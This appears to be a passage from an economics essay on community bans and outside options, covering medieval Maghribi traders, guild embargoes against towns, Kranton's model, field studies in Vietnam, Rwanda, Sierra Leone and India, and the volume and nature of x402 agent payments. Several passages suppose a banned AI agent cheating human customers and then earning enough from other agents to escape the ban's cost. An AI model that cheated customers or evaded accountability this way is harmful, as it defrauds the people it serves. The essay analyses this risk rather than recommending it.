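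The two sides have since moved somewhat closer. In the published article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally. *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, by the legal scholar Bernstein, offers a reading that can fit much of what both sides found. It describes the Maghribis as a "bridge and cluster" network, in which closely connected groups are linked by a few traders with contacts in more than one. Bernstein argues that such a network can sustain community enforcement under looser conditions than Greif's model requires, and that the critics' facts therefore do not refute Greif's central claim.

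If Bernstein is right, a cheat would have had to move to a cluster that news of his cheating did not reach. But the traders who carried news between clusters presumably also made introductions, so a cheat who went far enough to escape his reputation would have arrived with no one to recommend him.

### Could a cheat find other work?

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, an agent who cheated could still find work with many other merchants. Only his victim and the victim's close associates would have avoided him. Other Maghribis might not have heard of the offence or believed it, and Muslim merchants could hire him knowing they could take him to court. Agents would then have been honest mainly because they feared a lawsuit or the loss of a valuable partner.

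Greif argues that a cheat lost most of his possible Maghribi employers at once, and that outsiders were unlikely to hire him because they would have had to pay him more to keep him honest. Greif accepts that many dealings with outsiders would undermine the boycott, so the low percentages matter a great deal to his case.

These percentages measure how often Maghribis dealt with Muslims, not whether Muslims would deal with a Maghribi expelled by the other Maghribis. The mixed partnerships show that some Muslims trusted Maghribis in good standing, but neither side gives an example of an outsider hiring an expelled Maghribi or refusing to.

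We can learn slightly more from the lawsuits. In 1085, Yahuda ben Musa tried to sue a former partner who had avoided him for years and sent neither money nor accounts. The partner had made a large profit by trading with Byzantine merchants. In another case, a trader sent his brother to Fustat with goods to sell, and the brother became an alchemist's pupil. Greif cites both cases as support for his theory, because the agents seem to have cheated when it was unusually profitable. They also fit the idea that alternatives weaken a ban, since the alchemist's pupil no longer saw his future in trade and the other man had done well with outsiders. But these are only two cases, and we know them mainly from the accusers.

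Yahya, the trader in Tunisia, seems to have had worse prospects. His name later appears on a list of people who received charity from the Jewish community. But he was also liable for his father's debts, so we cannot tell whether other traders' hostility made him poor.

### When merchants boycotted a town

Merchants also used boycotts against rulers. A medieval ruler could seize foreign merchants' goods, or save money by not protecting them from pirates and mobs, and the merchants had no higher authority to appeal to. In 1994, Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued that merchant guilds dealt with this problem by threatening an embargo, in which all their members would stop trading with a town. Greif's 2006 book retells the argument in the chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. Here the potential cheat is the town, and its outside option is the income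 from merchants who don't join the embargo.

In the model, the total value of trade, f(x), depends on the number of merchants who visit the town, x, and peaks at x*. Near x*, an extra merchant adds almost nothing to total trade because he mostly takes business from the others. The town can therefore save the cost of protecting him and lose almost nothing if he leaves.

Suppose 100 merchants visit a town and their trade is worth 10,000 per period, or 100 each. If only n merchants come, trade is worth 10,000 − (100 − n)². The town takes 10 per cent of the trade in taxes and spends half of that on protection, which leaves it with 500 when all 100 merchants come. Its discount factor is 0.9.

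The town saves 5 by leaving one merchant unprotected. If only he stays away afterwards, trade falls by 1 per period, which costs the town 0.45 in present value. If two friends leave with him, the town loses 4.05, still less than it saved. If all 100 merchants leave, it loses 4,500, far more than the 500 at most it could have saved by abandoning them all. More generally, a complete embargo deters the town if c ≤ [δ/(1−δ)](t − c), where t is the tax and c the cost of protection per unit of trade. This is the condition for an effective ban when the outside option is zero.

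A town that can turn to other merchants is much harder to punish. If ten of the 100 merchants come from one place and leave together, the town loses 45, but it can save 50 by not protecting them, so their boycott cannot deter it, however disciplined they are. A boycott by twenty merchants could deter it, because the town would lose 180 and save only 100.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) argue in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that the need for collective action depends on how the model treats costs. The model assumes that a town that stops protecting one merchant in 100 saves a hundredth of its protection budget, even though he adds almost nothing to the trade it has to protect. If the town saved only the extra cost of protecting him, his own threat to leave would work as well as an embargo. But if the town gains by seizing goods, as the ruler of Tabriz did to Genoese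 merchants in 1340, collective action is needed again.

### Why breaking an embargo pays

Suppose the guild in the example calls an embargo and one merchant ignores it. With no competitors in the town, he does trade worth 199, almost twice as much as before. He can also expect the town to treat him well. His threat to leave was nearly worthless when 99 other merchants were there, but it is now enough to protect him because he is the town's only source of taxes. Abandoning him would save the town about 10, while losing him would cost it about 90.

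Others can follow him. In this example, the town can credibly promise to protect up to 94 merchants, even if each can only threaten to leave by himself. It could therefore abandon six merchants, saving 30, and lose only about 16 once the other 94 returned.

In theory, an embargo could hold without enforcement if every merchant expected the town to rob anyone who returned. Greif finds this implausible, because a town desperate for trade has a strong reason to welcome merchants who break the embargo.

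The same temptation could arise with a banned AI agent. It might offer a discount to customers who ignored the ban, and they could have some trust in it because it would depend on their business. This counts against Greif's argument that employers prefer agents with clean records.

### Bruges and the German towns

German merchants in Bruges belonged to a *Kontor*, a local organisation open to any German merchant who came to the city. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. The Germans returned after two years of negotiation produced a new agreement. Bruges soon broke its promises to them, but kept those it had made to other foreign merchants, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards. Greif argues that this happened because the *Kontor* could speak only for the Germans in Bruges at the time and had no power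 over merchants at home who might come during an embargo.

The German towns did have that power, and they began to use it together. When Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, the towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway. They stationed ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers, and a famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Bremen had refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every German *Kontor*. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans imposed an embargo on Bruges without help from other foreigners, and this time the city kept the agreement that followed.

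Around 1350 Bruges and the German merchants quarrelled again, mainly because the city would not compensate them for losses they had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, held its first general assembly and put the merchants' *Kontor* in Bruges under its authority. The Hansa declared an embargo in 1358 and threatened to expel permanently any town or merchant who broke it. Bruges offered trading privileges to towns that would defy the Hansa. Kampen, a non-member, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. In 1360 Bruges came to terms and granted privileges in enough detail that it could not easily reinterpret them later.

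Bruges had other trading partners in 1358 but still gave in. Presumably Kampen and the other outsiders could not replace enough of the lost trade, though the chapter gives no figures. In the numerical example, if ten outsiders kept trading with the town while the other 90 traders embargoed it, the town would keep 19 per cent of its income. Cologne's merchants might have helped Bruges much more, but they would have lost their place in the Hansa for trading with it.

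Guilds elsewhere had a similar hold over their members. In England, a local guild often controlled retail trade in its town and exempted its members from tolls. These privileges gave a merchant something to lose at home if he broke an embargo abroad. Under a Flemish rule of 1240, a merchant from Ypres or Douai who defied the guild could not lodge or eat with the other merchants, or sell or ship his cloth with them, and anyone who ignored this ban had to pay five shillings. Genoa was strict too. In 1343, a Genoese merchant travelled home through Tabriz while Genoa had the city under embargo, and his father had to justify the journey to the board of overseas trade. The board acquitted the merchant because illness had forced him to take that route and he had carried no merchandise.

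Von der Fehr and Harbord doubt that guilds needed to force their members to comply with embargoes. They argue that merchants used embargoes only when a town refused to compensate those it had failed to protect. If the model includes a demand for compensation, each merchant does better to stay away until the town pays. The guild still has to control its membership and tell merchants about offences, but it does not have to punish embargo breakers. Von der Fehr and Harbord defend the same conclusion in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (2018).

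Several of the embargoes fit this account. The Hansa's dispute with Bruges was largely about compensation, and Genoa lifted its embargo of Tabriz in 1344 after the ruler promised to repay what he had taken. Yet the Hansa also threatened permanent expulsion in the Bruges dispute, and the German towns had earlier spent money patrolling the Danish straits. They evidently expected some merchants to break the embargoes. Compensation may have made an embargo easier to sustain, but the organizers did not rely on it alone.

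### The fate of the excluded

The embargo of 1358 shows that a boycott can work even when its target has other partners, if those partners cannot replace most of the lost trade. The boycotters also need somewhere else to trade. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily raised the tariff on Jewish traders from the usual 5 per cent to 10. The Maghribis sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler withdrew the increase. If they had depended on Sicily, the embargo might have hurt them more than him. Human customers would similarly hurt themselves by banning an AI agent for which they had no good substitute.

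A town is easier to ban than a trader because it cannot move or take a new name. The closest thing to a ban on individuals in the guild records is an agreement of 1261, in which merchants from five Flemish towns decided not to buy from any English wool seller who cheated one of them and refused to make amends. Each town appointed a man to judge complaints. But we cannot tell from the agreement whether a banned seller could find buyers from elsewhere.

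The Geniza has a similar gap. A Muslim merchant who hired an expelled Maghribi had no reason to leave his letters in a synagogue, so a trader who found good work among Muslims could disappear from the records as completely as a ruined one. Neither Greif nor his critics cite figures for what any accused trader earned before and after the accusation. Without them, we cannot calculate how much any Maghribi lost by being excluded, or how much better his alternatives would have had to be for cheating to be profitable.

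## What happens to informal enforcement when an alternative market grows?

The medieval records do not establish what a banned trader could earn elsewhere. Economists who study present-day markets can ask traders about their alternatives, or watch what happens when new ones appear. The theory so far has also treated the value of the outside option as fixed. But if the alternative is a market, its value depends on how many other people use it, and more people will use it as personal agreements break down.

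### Personal partners and an anonymous market

*Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton 1996) models a population in which people trade in one of two ways. Some have a personal partner, and the two exchange goods over time without money. The rest use an anonymous market, where they sell for money and then look for someone who sells what they want. Each person makes one good but wants different goods at different times, so a partner often can't supply what the other wants. The market has every good but takes time to search.

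Searching is easier in a larger market. Buyers know where people make the good they want, but they may find nobody there, or find that another buyer has come first. If half the people in the market hold money at any time, a buyer's chance of finding a seller in a given round is

1 − e^(−μ/2),

where μ is the share of the population that uses the market. The chance is about 5 per cent when a tenth of the population uses the market, 22 per cent when half does and 39 per cent when everyone does.

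Personal partners keep each other honest by threatening to end the relationship. The temptation to cheat is strongest when one partner asks for something and has nothing the other wants in return. The other partner will still supply it, at a cost of c to herself, if

c ≤ δ²V_R − δV_M(μ).

Here V_R is the value of the relationship, V_M(μ) is the value of joining a market of size μ, and δ is the discount factor for one round. V_R is discounted by δ² because the next exchange in the relationship is two rounds away, while she could enter the market in the next round. This is the familiar condition for honesty, with the market as the outside option. As μ rises, V_M rises, and partners can rely on each other only for smaller favours. In a large enough market, they may not be able to rely on each other at all.

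Kranton then lets the size of the market change. In each round, newcomers replace the people who die and choose whichever way of trading was worth more in the previous round. If personal agreements still hold, newcomers prefer them, so the market shrinks and the agreements become easier to enforce. If the agreements have stopped working, newcomers join the market, which makes searching easier still. Eventually everyone trades the same way, and the initial size of the market determines which way.

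### Why the starting point matters

A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Every good costs 2 to make and is worth 10 to someone who wants it, and δ is 0.8. The table compares two populations. In the first, people's wants are broad enough that a partner has something suitable 45 per cent of the time. In the second, wants are more specialised, and the figure is 30 per cent.

| | Broad wants (45 per cent) | Specialised wants (30 per cent) |
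|---|---|---|
| Value of a personal relationship | 9 | 6 |
| Value of the market if everyone uses it | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Market share above which personal trade collapses | 54 per cent | 24 per cent |

People with broad wants do best if everyone has a personal partner, but if 60 per cent of them start out in the market, personal trade collapses. A market of that size is worth only 5.2, much less than a working relationship, but this is enough that someone who refuses her partner saves 2 and loses only 1.6 after discounting. Partners foresee this and stop relying on each other, and everyone ends up in a market worth 7.9 instead of a relationship worth 9. If 50 per cent had started in the market, someone who refused her partner would have lost 2.2, and personal trade would have survived and spread.

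The opposite mistake is possible among people with specialised wants, who would do best if everyone used the market. If only 20 per cent use it at first, it is worth only 1.9, so newcomers choose personal partners and the market gradually disappears. Kranton sees something like this in Diane Singerman's account of Cairo, where people used personal connections to find jobs and to obtain subsidised goods such as laundry soap. The soap then ran out for people without connections, which gave them good reason to form connections of their own.

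A growing market therefore weakens the punishment of cheats, but it also offers gains from wider trade. In both columns of the table, a large market makes personal agreements unenforceable. People with broad wants end up worse off, but people with specialised wants gain more from the market than they lose, so the collapse of informal enforcement is not by itself evidence of harm.

Some features of the model make personal trade more fragile than a community's ban would be. Only the cheated partner punishes, so a cheat loses just one relationship. Kranton suggests that networks of partners would last longer, because cheating one member could damage relations with others and because a network supplies a greater variety of goods. Other features make personal trade less fragile. A cheat cannot find a new personal partner, and people in the market exchange goods for money on the spot. The market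 thus gives a cheat an income but no new position of trust. In Greif's wage model, this was the less damaging kind of alternative.

If trade among AI agents had a similar threshold, it could grow for a long time with little effect on bans by human communities and then undermine them fairly quickly. The change might be less complete than in Kranton's model, where people must choose one way of trading, because an AI agent can serve human customers and other agents at the same time.

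### The !Kung and the shops

Kranton's example of a market destroying personal exchange comes from John Yellen's description of the !Kung, who lived by hunting and gathering in the Kalahari desert. Hunters shared the meat of large animals outside their own families and expected the same in return later. People also exchanged gifts, such as knives or iron spears, with partners they were not related to. They gave these gifts at irregular intervals, so one partner was always in debt to the other. Huts faced the centre of the village and families cooked outside, where their neighbours could see what they ate.

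After the government of Botswana encouraged trade with the !Kung, they began to acquire and keep goods they had never been able to get before. Their huts no longer faced the centre, and they moved their hearths indoors. Yellen thought they may have been ashamed of not sharing. They also took up farming, although he did not believe it was more efficient in itself.

Kranton gives two reasons for the change. Punishment weakened because people who failed to share could now get goods elsewhere, so losing a partner hurt less. People also gained from wider trade, because the market had things that no partner could make. Yellen's account doesn't show how much each reason mattered, and Kranton cites no figures for what a family could obtain through trade. Yellen's account does suggest another way that alternatives can weaken enforcement. Once families ate indoors, their neighbours could no longer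 easily see who had meat and was not sharing it.

### Less trust where partners are easy to replace

Private firms in Vietnam in the 1990s had little choice but to rely on informal enforcement. In *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, McMillan and Woodruff (1999) surveyed 259 of them in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, and 91 per cent of the managers they asked said that courts could not enforce a contract with a customer. They measured trust by the share of the bill that a manufacturer let a customer pay after delivery. The average was 38 per cent, but in almost half of the relationships the customer had to pay in full by delivery.

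A customer who has received goods on credit can refuse to pay and buy from someone else next time, so credit should be riskier where other suppliers are close. McMillan and Woodruff found that manufacturers also gave less credit there. The share of the bill that customers paid after delivery was about 13 percentage points lower if a manufacturer's main competitor was in the same neighbourhood. It was almost one point lower again for each additional manufacturer of similar goods within a kilometre.

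Nearby competitors are only a rough measure of a customer's alternatives, since the customer may know suppliers farther away. The survey's more direct measures give weaker support. For 195 relationships, manufacturers estimated how long the customer would need to find another supplier. Customers who would need more than a week were more likely to get credit. Manufacturers also said how quickly they could replace their own suppliers. Those who could do so within a day received 11 points less credit, but needing more than a week made no difference compared with needing a few days. Both differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level. These measures do not show whether another supplier would have accepted a customer known to have defaulted.

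Some suppliers seem to have punished defaulters together. Manufacturers who talked at least once a month with a customer's other suppliers gave that customer 19 points more credit. The difference remained after four years of dealing with a customer. McMillan and Woodruff take this as a sign that the threat of collective punishment was at work, because talk that only revealed which customers were reliable should have mattered less as manufacturers gained their own experience of them. They acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, since a manufacturer who gives more credit has more reason to ask around. Among foreign customers, talk with other suppliers had no clear connection with credit, probably because these customers had less to fear from a bad name among Vietnamese suppliers.

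Neighbourhoods with many similar firms may differ from others in ways that a survey does not capture. *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2020) gets around this problem in a study of Rwandan coffee mills, which lend farmers money and supplies before the harvest. Farmers then sell the mill their coffee cherries, the fruit that contains the beans, and let it pay part of the price later. The courts do little to enforce either side's promises. A farmer who has accepted a loan can sell to a rival mill, and a mill can fail to make the later payment. In 2012, Macchiavello and Morjaria surveyed the managers of nearly all the country's mills and about five farmers per mill, and combined their answers into an index of how much each mill and its farmers relied on these promises.

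The average mill had six competitors within 10 kilometres. Comparing mills with more and fewer competitors could mislead, for instance if new mills opened where farmers were already unhappy with the old one. Macchiavello and Morjaria therefore used criteria that engineers had drawn up in the early 2000s for choosing mill sites, such as being near a spring and a road. They compared mills with equally suitable land nearby but different amounts of suitable land between 5 and 10 kilometres away. Mills with more suitable land at that distance had more competitors. They estimate that one additional competitor lowers the index by 0.28 standard deviations.

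Better jobs or savings banks in the outer ring could also have produced this result by making farmers less dependent on mills. But when Macchiavello and Morjaria later surveyed farmers, they found no connection between the outer ring's suitability and other income, wages or bank accounts.

The number of competing mills roughly measures a farmer's outside option, because each mill is another place he could sell, but it does not show what he would earn there. Competition also affects more than the outside option. Among farmers whose mills had equally many competitors, those who lived nearer to the competing mills had weaker relationships with their own mill, as one would expect if better alternatives made breaking promises more tempting. Relationships also suffered when a mill faced competitors to which the farmer could not sell. Those competitors did not improve his alternatives, but they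 took business from his mill, and in Macchiavello and Morjaria's model a less profitable mill is more likely to close, which makes its promises less credible. The drop of 0.28 therefore combines the effects of a better outside option and a less valuable relationship, and probably overstates the effect of the outside option alone.

### Do the gains from trade make up for the loss?

In Rwanda, an additional mill raised the harvest price that farmers reported for coffee cherries by only about 1 per cent. Their revenue from coffee fell by about 8 per cent, although the revenue estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Farmers produced as much coffee as before but sold less of it to mills and processed more at home, which brought in the equivalent of about 140 Rwandan francs per kilogram of cherries, compared with about 200 from a mill.

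Farmers accepted the lower price because they needed a way to save. A mill they trusted could hold back part of the payment until after the harvest, when they would need the money. If they did not trust it, they could process the coffee at home and store it until they needed cash. Even a competitive price at harvest would not have solved that problem. The mills lost too, as they processed less coffee and their costs per kilogram rose by 4.6 per cent. Macchiavello and Morjaria caution that they estimated the effect of one more mill where there were already about six. Their result does not show that farmers would be better off with a single buyer.

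The Vietnamese survey shows a possible drawback of close relationships. McMillan and Woodruff asked managers what they would do if an unfamiliar supplier offered an input for 10 per cent less than their current supplier charged. Only 29 per cent would have switched, while 53 per cent would have bought from both and 19 per cent would have refused the offer. Their caution may have been sensible when nobody could sue a bad supplier, but it also kept out good ones. There was some evidence that firms with few alternative suppliers grew more slowly. More alternatives might therefore have made these firms better off even while reducing the credit they could get, but the survey provides no estimate of the overall effect.

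In Sierra Leone the gains from competition were much clearer. *Relationships on the Rocks* (Ghani and Reed, 2022) studies the sale of ice to fishing firms around Freetown, where one manufacturer at first supplied all the ice through five independent retailers. The project took place in 2013–2014 with a sample of 154 firms, according to *Risk and Relationships in Ice Retail in the Sierra Leone Fishing Industry*, by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. With ice on board, crews could stay at sea longer and catch more valuable fish. If the ice came late, they could lose a day's fishing. When ice was short, retailers first served their loyal customers, those who would wait for their usual retailer even if they could get ice sooner from someone else.

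Four more manufacturers then entered the market and more than doubled the industry's capacity. The price of ice fell and deliveries became more punctual. Fishing firms used ice to catch more fish, and consumers paid less for fish. Once ice was plentiful, a retailer could no longer do much harm by putting a disloyal customer at the back of the queue, and customers began to switch between retailers.

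This study comes closer than the other two to observing the outside option as it changed, because Ghani and Reed recorded the price and punctuality of ice deliveries before and after the new manufacturers arrived. The timing of their arrival also seems to have had little to do with relations between retailers and fishermen. Two of the new manufacturers had saved enough from selling packaged water and ice cubes to buy industrial machines, and the other two used a new financing offer from an importer. But the recorded prices and delivery times reflect what ordinary customers could get from other sellers, and a fisherman known for not paying might have been offered worse terms.

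### New promises in place of old ones

The retailers in Sierra Leone lost their regular customers only temporarily. They started to let more fishermen pay after the trip, once the fishermen had sold their catch, and they gave this credit mostly to those they had already considered loyal. Switching declined again. New retailers had entered the market, but the established ones kept about the same share of sales as before.

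A likely reason is that the new manufacturers made ice easy to find, but credit remained harder to get. A fisherman who failed to pay could still buy ice elsewhere, but probably only by paying in advance. The retailers who had known him for years could best judge whether he would pay, and Ghani and Reed think this knowledge helped those retailers hold off newcomers.

Credit in Sierra Leone grew most at the wharf that already had several competing retailers, but Vietnamese manufacturers with competitors nearby gave less credit, and Rwandan mills with more competitors made fewer promises. Loan length may explain part of the difference. A fisherman owed money for a few days, while a coffee farmer could owe it for a whole season, had more to gain by defaulting, and had a harvest that rival mills were eager to buy. Ghani and Reed also cite Raymond Fisman and Mayank Raturi, who found more credit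 in competitive markets in Africa. They argued that customers have to make an effort to prove themselves creditworthy, and may not bother if the only seller will then take all the benefit. Competition gives customers a reason to make that effort, so alternatives can encourage people to earn trust even though they also make it more tempting to abuse it.

### People who do not use the new market

Microcredit in India affected people who were unlikely to use it. In *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets* (2024), Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues followed 75 villages in Karnataka, 43 of which gained access to a microcredit lender. Social networks shrank more in those 43 villages than in the others. Ties between households that were unlikely to borrow disappeared at least as often as ties involving likely borrowers. There was a similar pattern in Hyderabad,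 where a lender had randomly chosen which neighbourhoods to enter first.

The study records the arrival of a lender, which gave households that could use its loans a better alternative to informal borrowing. It does not measure what any household could have borrowed after falling out with its neighbours. Weaker punishment of cheats also does not easily explain the lost ties between households unlikely to borrow from the lender, since neither household had gained a good alternative. Banerjee and colleagues instead suggest that people form and keep ties partly through chance meetings, so when some households put less effort into socialising, everyone meets fewer people. The households unlikely to borrow from the lender lost the most informal borrowing and help through bad times.

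A new market could weaken a community's ban even against someone who has no access to the market, if it leaves the community's members with fewer ties to one another. News of an offence would then reach fewer people, and the cheat would lose fewer partners when it did. Kranton's model does not include this effect, because each pair of personal partners in it is unaffected by how many other pairs there are.

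### Expulsion in the laboratory

None of these field studies followed people after a community expelled them. Experimenters can do this, and they can also decide how much expelled people earn.

In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) put 96 students at the University of Bonn into groups of six. In each round, every member received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.6 to every member of the group. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each member did better by keeping their own tokens. Each group played ten rounds under these rules and another ten in which members could also vote after each round to expel someone, with three votes enough in a full group. Expelled players still received 10 tokens per round but had no part in the fund for the rest of those ten rounds.

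Without expulsion, contributions fell sharply, as they usually do in such games. With it, the players who remained contributed over 80 per cent of their tokens after the first few rounds. Expulsion left fewer people paying into the fund, but the average was still around 70 per cent when expelled players were counted as contributing nothing. The groups expelled 33 players, 16 of them in the first two rounds. Contributions dropped towards the end, when players had little future income left to lose.

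The design made expulsion very costly. In a group of six where everyone contributes fully, each member earns 36 per round. A member who keeps his tokens gains 4 in that round, but if the others expel him, he earns 10 in each later round, a loss of 26 each time. Even if expelled players could have earned 30 elsewhere, a single round outside a fully cooperative group would have lost them 6, more than the 4 they gained by cheating. The experiment therefore shows that people will use expulsion and respond to it when the alternative is poor, but not how good an alternative must be before they stop caring about expulsion.

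Maier-Rigaud and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman in which groups of 16 could expel members by majority vote. Expelled members then played the same kind of game in another group on poorer terms. Those who remained in the original group contributed almost the maximum. The threat of expulsion still worked even though players had a second group to join, presumably because they expected to earn considerably less there.

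Maier-Rigaud and colleagues suspected that a second group would weaken the effect of expulsion and make it more like a chance to opt out. Contributions were higher in the experiment where the expelled had a group of their own, but the two experiments also differed in group size and in whether voters had to pay for an expulsion, so comparing them can't show whether the suspicion was right. A better test would keep everything else the same and raise the earnings in the second group step by step until members of the first stopped contributing.

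A group of expelled players also has limited value to its members, because most of them were expelled for contributing too little and will earn little together unless they start to contribute. A banned AI agent would not face the same limit if it could join a market where most of the other agents had never been banned.

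## How much do AI agents trade with each other today?

A banned agent could support itself by trading with other AI agents only if those agents traded on a fairly large scale. Software already makes millions of automatic payments, and most published counts come from a system called x402, which settles on public blockchains that anyone can read. But a blockchain records only transfers between numbered accounts, so it doesn't show whether a payment bought anything or whether either party was an AI agent.

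### How an agent pays

In 1997, the engineers writing the web's rules reserved the code 402 for "Payment Required". Card fees made small payments uneconomic, so websites relied on advertising. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, revived the code as the basis of a payment protocol called x402.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes how an agent pays a web server. The agent requests something, such as a market price or an answer from an AI model. The server replies with code 402 and the amount due. The agent signs an authorisation to pay and resends its request with the authorisation attached. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the blockchain's fee. The agent needs no account with the seller, and no person approves the purchase.

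Agents pay in stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of the value settled in USDC, a dollar stablecoin that its issuer can freeze.

The buyer pays first, so a dishonest seller could keep the money and deliver nothing, but would usually gain only a few cents. In Greif's wage model, a ban was weakened most when the banned agent could find another position of trust. Selling data for a few cents at a time gives a banned agent some outside income, but nobody has to trust it with much.

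Mastercard entered this market in June 2026 with Agent Pay for Machines. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), the service extends Mastercard's existing payment programme for agents to very small and frequent payments, which can settle by card, stablecoin or other means. Mastercard's example is a merchant's agent that sets up an online shop by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. The service can support credentials for agents, limits on what they do, and guaranteed settlement. Mastercard could presumably refuse or withdraw an agent's credentials, whereas anyone with a funded wallet can use x402.

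### The headline count

The best-known figures come from *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, which the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis published on 14 October 2026. Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* that Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments by the end of September on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The total was about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 per cent of the payments were for less than 10 cents, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*.

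The sums are small. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), reporting on the same research, puts the total across all blockchains at over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million, an average of about 30 cents each. The typical payment is well below that average because a few larger payments make up most of the total value. By early 2026, payments of over a dollar made up 95 per cent of the value.

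According to FintecDaily, the largest category of purchases was inference, which means paying an AI model to answer a query or write some code. Data and search services came next, followed by software security checks and financial information. Wallets in the United States made 88 per cent of the payments for inference. Wallets in China made about 90 per cent of those for security checks, mostly to AgentLISA, an automated service that audits blockchain programs. Of all these purchases, the payments to AgentLISA are probably the closest to one AI agent hiring another, though the company behind it presumably keeps the money.

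Other researchers have reached different totals. Hodge, of the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, found 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which uses data from the analytics firm Artemis, counts 109.6 million payments worth $15 million up to April 2026, excluding those identified as tests or self-dealing.

Some much larger figures include transfers that have nothing to do with agents. Bitquery, another analytics firm, found that $2.59 billion moved by the same payment method in a single August. Excluding one contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains reduced the total to $317 million. That total probably still includes many transfers unrelated to x402, because other applications use the same kind of signed authorisation. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that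 counting every such transfer on Base, instead of only those sent by known x402 facilitators, raises the total from $44 million to $772 million.

### Payments that go nowhere

Ling and colleagues also examined whether the payments reached anyone other than the payer. They collected the 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, then traced the money into and out of each wallet. They called a payment fictitious if a wallet paid itself, or if the payment was made within a group of wallets that no money ever left. They called it internal if the payer and recipient belonged to a linked group, usually because the same source had funded them, but some money did leave the group. The rest went to recipients they could not connect to the payer.

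| | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2 per cent | 54.1 per cent |
| Internal | 63.8 per cent | 16.8 per cent |
| No link found between payer and recipient | 15.0 per cent | 29.1 per cent |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal group belonged to an operator called lnpay. It gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and they made 31.6 million payments to an address that lnpay also controlled. About 98 per cent of the money then went back to the account that had funded the wallets.

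Operators have a reason to do this, because public indexes rank services by the number of payments they complete, and some cryptocurrency projects use the same measure to promote their tokens. It has also cost them very little, because the facilitators paid the blockchain fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. When the largest facilitator began charging on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell by nearly 700,000.

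Some of the 85 per cent of payments that looked internal may have been genuine purchases, because a company that holds wallets for many customers would fund them all from one account. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) stresses that the classification does not establish intent or rule out real business away from the blockchain. Still, we cannot count those payments as trade between independent parties.

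Genuine trade came to at most $20.3 million, the total of the payments that were not provably fictitious. Only $187,861 of that went from apparently unrelated payers to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. Some of the rest may have gone to private services that do not advertise, and some may not have paid for anything.

### Who is buying and who is selling

Hodge tried to estimate how many of the buyers were AI agents. He first removed self-payments, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. The looser of his two tests then counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller.

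Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the remaining money, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025, passed these tests. The tests could easily be wrong in either direction. An agent that always buys the same thing at the same price would fail them, as Hodge acknowledges, and an ordinary script that buys several things at different prices could pass the looser test. Agents and scripts leave the same record on a blockchain, so blockchain data can't be used to tell them apart.

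Neither study directly identifies the sellers, but the pattern of payments is indirect evidence of what they are. If agents traded with one another, many wallets would both buy and sell, and sellers would often share customers, but Ling and colleagues found very little of either. Money mostly went one way, from a set of payers to a single recipient, and a typical pair of the 40 largest recipients had no payers in common. They note that an ordinary company charging for access to its data would produce the same one-way pattern. The records therefore look more like software buying from websites, along with a lot of money moving in circles, than like agents trading among themselves.

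Wallets in the fictitious and internal groups paid at almost the same rate all day and night, but those that paid advertised services usually had a clear daily rhythm. This suggests that people initiated much of the genuine demand, even where software made the payments.

Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, told Grigera Naón that "true AI-to-AI commerce" would need the speed and low cost that the x402 payment system offers. His comment doesn't show that such trade is already taking place.

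### What a banned agent could earn there

A ban matters to a seller mainly because of the income it could lose, and most sellers earn almost nothing. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue contained over 25,000 listings on Base, but they directed payments to only 811 separate recipients. Of these, 624 had received a payment, and half of those had each taken in less than $4 in total. Only 97 had earned $100 or more, and the largest earners received most of their income from wallets in their own group.

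In the ten-partner example from the first section, a ban failed once the trader could replace about two-thirds of his income elsewhere. By the same ratio, an agent that earned $1,000 a month from human customers would need about $670 a month from other buyers after a ban. The catalogue services together received about $670 a day from payers with no apparent link to them. To be no worse off for cheating, a banned agent would have to win about a thirtieth of those payments while competing with sellers that nobody had banned.

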